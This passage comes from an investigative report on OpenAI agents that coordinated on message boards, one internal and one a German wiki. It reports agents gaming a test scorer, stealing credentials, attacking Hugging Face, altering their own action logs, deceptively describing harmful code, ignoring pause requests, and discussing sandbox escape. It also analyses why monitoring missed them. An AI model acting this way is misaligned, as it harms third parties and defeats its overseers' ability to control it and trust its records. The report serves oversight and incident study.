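The table shows what kinds of remarks the agents made, but not which plans the remarks served. An answer to a question could be part of an attack or help with an ordinary task. The investigators had a model pick out the messages that mattered most to each agent that wrote or read them, then sort these by project using the surrounding context. Kaminka and colleagues' program could match a helicopter pilot's message to a plan the operators had written in advance, but these investigators had to draw up the list of projects as they went, and ended up with 56 categories. The model often confused attempts to trick the test's scorer with attempts to tamper with records, so the investigators merged those two categories.

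The messages were hard to understand without context. The first one on the board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for ideas because no other part of the program used the data affected by its assigned flaw. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of some large project until their third visit, when they learned that it was part of an agent's name. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

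Wijk and colleagues also tested whether they had the right transcripts. They took 100 random messages and searched for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and a likely author in another six, and could not trace the remaining message. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, although one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%.

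An earlier version of this check had found that the first transcripts OpenAI supplied, about 285 of them, covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. They had been chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Choosing transcripts this way also risks making the whole group look like intruders, because agents that used the board for other purposes are less likely to appear. The final set included any agent that a simple search had linked to the board.

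Once the investigators had identified both writers and readers, they could sometimes tell whether an agent had copied an idea or arrived at it independently. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent did the same, describing it in its chain of thought as its own solution to the board's overcrowding. Later still, an agent inspected someone else's mailbox and decided to adopt the "new convention". From the messages alone, the idea could easily have seemed to spread from the first mailbox to the other two.

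### One plan or several

Early on 9 July, the agent that had started the board handed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call this second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed on parts of the work.

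The investigators traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents back to their origins to see how far the influence of PHASEONE[big] reached. Nine of the agents had at some point received work that descended from it. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

PHASEONE[big] was not in charge of everything. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of a request by the board's founder for login details. PHASEONE[big] gave out some assignments and seems to have lost interest when the agents it sent found no link between Hugging Face's systems and its own task. Agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. They worked on several overlapping projects with changing members. Most of these projects had the same aim, to get a passing score on tasks that couldn't be solved properly.

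The best evidence that these projects were joint plans is that some agents risked their own results for the others. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably make their own tasks unsolvable but would give the rest of the group information. Others arranged for details about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers, when the details could no longer help them. An agent that wanted only to pass its own test would have had little reason to do either.

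However, the agents often considered the sacrifice small. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and some volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances. The agent that first proposed sending back details about the scorer decided not to do so itself because the risk to its own task was too high.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The early public explanation was that the agents wanted to cheat by stealing answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the attack this way in July, and OpenAI's technical report gives a similar account.

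Someone who saw only the break-in couldn't easily tell these motives apart. The agents copied private test data, which might contain answers or clues about scoring. What separates the two explanations is information about what the agents already had and what they believed:

| What the investigators found | If the agents wanted answers | If they wanted to understand the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| They looked for private test data and records of other agents' attempts | Expected | Expected |
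| They kept going after working out how to produce the flags | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Many joined although they were confident that their task was impossible | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Their chains of thought discussed getting the scorer's source code | Not expected | Expected |

The flags are the most telling evidence. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that most of the agents had the correct flag, often days before they stopped attacking Hugging Face. They thought submitting it wouldn't be enough, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. But OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

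An observer who assumed that the agents knew the real scoring rule would have found their behaviour irrational. The observer has to work out what the agents would do given a false belief, as in the test in which Sally looks for an object where she left it, not knowing it has been moved.

The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the reasons that appeared in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

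| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The difference between 97 and 89 is too small to favour either explanation. When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. These categories overlap, because an agent might look for records of past attempts to see how they were scored. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully. The sample also came from a single hour, when the attack was already succeeding, so it may not represent the agents that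 started it. The board's founder first asked for login details so it could open a dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test, which sounds closer to looking for solutions.

The evidence is therefore strong that the agents weren't seeking the flags themselves. It is weaker on whether they cared more about the scorer than about finding worked solutions that would satisfy it. OpenAI counts both flags and worked solutions as answers, so part of the disagreement is about what "answer" means.

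Some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, most of them quickly. The kind of conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured may explain some of this, although these agents also shared an aim.

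A few agents refused to join the attack, and OpenAI quotes some that called it unethical after reading about it. A monitor that treated every agent on the board as a member of the coalition would have wrongly flagged them.

### What weakened the reconstruction

The biggest weakness was that the investigators depended on AI analysts, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One analyst missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch any analyst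 lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

The records were also incomplete. Agents sometimes communicated through other channels, and most transcripts were missing small parts. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent checked a clock. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could make an agent that joined a plan look like the one that started it.

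The investigators also could not rerun the events, because about 95% of the agents were running on an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Rose and colleagues' test of causality would delete PHASEONE[big]'s assignments and check whether the recipients still acted the same way. Without that test, the record of assignments shows who received work from whom, but not what the recipients would have done without the assignments.

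OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they note otherwise. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report.

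Finally, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had altered the record of commands they ran or the results. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since their search missed at least one known case and subtler changes would have been harder to find. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer they imagined, not human investigators.

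OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with altered results in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. The transcripts could have come from a different log, which would explain the discrepancy, but neither report makes clear whether they did.

Actions are normally harder to fake than words, but an investigator usually sees a log of the actions, and these agents could change the log. They showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, and a search found no attempts to do so. The conclusions about motive depend mostly on that reasoning and on messages that other agents read and acted on, so small false entries in the action logs are unlikely to overturn them. Such entries would matter more for establishing exactly what one agent did. Investigators could also compare two companies' records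 of the attack. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after detecting their theft.

### Why monitoring did not stop the agents

OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were communicating:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not recognise the board's significance |
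| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the software store, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July |
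| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of account permissions | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

The last alarm came too late to protect Hugging Face, which had locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. Many of the agents had already stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine.

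The tools behind these alarms looked for suspicious activity on computers and networks. OpenAI also had programs that monitored chains of thought, which it used on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it had not turned them on for these tests. It had also left out its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, so the monitors probably do better on it than they would on a new one. OpenAI also doesn't say how often they raise false alarms.

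On 27 June responders found the message board and let the test continue, so more alarms alone wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If such alerts are usually false, staff will face constant pressure to explain them away.

### The message board on a German wiki

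On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, and a few other public wikis. DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

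The agents shared answers to test questions and ways around the restrictions on them. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that some posts discussed attacking the wiki or impersonating its moderators. This appears to be the wiki that De Marzo, Albore and Garcia used to study how agents copy one another.

Von Arx and colleagues had no access to the agents' chains of thought, prompts or internal logs, so they had to infer who ran the agents, what task the agents were doing, and why they were posting.

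Three kinds of evidence suggested that the agents were OpenAI's. Agents identified themselves as OpenAI's in their posts. About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. Activity also fell after computers with OpenAI addresses visited the site on 21 June, as tbreak reports, although a few edits continued into July. None of these is conclusive alone, because anyone can type "OpenAI" into a post, many other companies use Azure, and the fall in activity could be a coincidence. Together they make a fairly strong case, because a hoaxer or another company's agents would have to match all three.

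TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson wouldn't say whether the agents were OpenAI's or when the company had learned about them. The spokesperson also complained that the researchers hadn't let OpenAI review their findings before publication.

The task is less certain. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* describes a series of questions about US statistics, with only a few seconds to answer each, and Willison's (2026) *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* also describes a web research test. Ars Technica suggests a test of hacking ability, but a research test better fits the shared answers and more than 100 messages, discovered later, in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents can discuss ways around restrictions without being in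 a hacking test. Still, Von Arx and colleagues could not establish exactly which test it was, or whether it was part of training.

### What the posts could not show

Some of the posts may have started as notes that agents wrote for themselves. OpenAI found that unauthorised message boards often began when other agents came across such a note. An agent that posts an answer might be helping others, hoping for help in return, or storing the answer for later. The investigators could check the chain of thought of the Hugging Face agents, but on the wiki they could rely only on the wording of posts and how other agents responded.

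The number of agents is also unclear. The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, but one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. TechSpot reports that the published dataset is smaller, with 14,666 edits under 3,103 names.

Agents that read the wiki and decided not to take part wouldn't appear in a collection of posts, so nobody can calculate what share of the agents who read it joined in. Investigators could calculate the share that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. There is also little evidence that the wiki agents saw themselves as a group. They used the word "swarm" in only three posts, although news reports used it freely.

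The two investigations had very different evidence for the same questions:

| Question | Attack on Hugging Face | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote a message? | Investigators linked 99 of 100 sampled messages to a particular agent | Names that the agents chose, and network addresses |
| What was the agents' task? | Known from their prompts | Inferred from questions and answers in the posts |
| Why did they take part? | Chains of thought, mostly as interpreted by AI analysts | Inferred from the posts alone |
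| Who refused? | Visible in chains of thought | Unknown |
| How much communication was elsewhere? | Probably a small share | Unknown |

Neither group of agents relied on hidden meanings like those Simmons's prisoners needed. The Hugging Face agents encoded files to fit them on the board, and the investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 encoded files they identified, far more than they had time to inspect. On 13 July, agents began adding cryptographic signatures to messages to prove who was writing, but they left the text readable.

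The main problem with the wiki was that nobody was looking. Its first known posts date from 11 May, one day before the first known message on OpenAI's internal board. The posts were public, but Von Arx and colleagues found them only in late August. Visits from OpenAI addresses in June suggest that someone there may have noticed the posts earlier, although an automated program could also have made those visits.

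Volunteer researchers soon found more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports about 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents had left links to help each other with tasks. Within about a week, Von Arx's group had found credible signs of agents on 23 more sites. "We have no idea how much is out there," she said in a report carried by Euronext. OpenAI did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it was contacting the sites' owners, and the man who hosts six of the affected wikis said he had not heard from the company.
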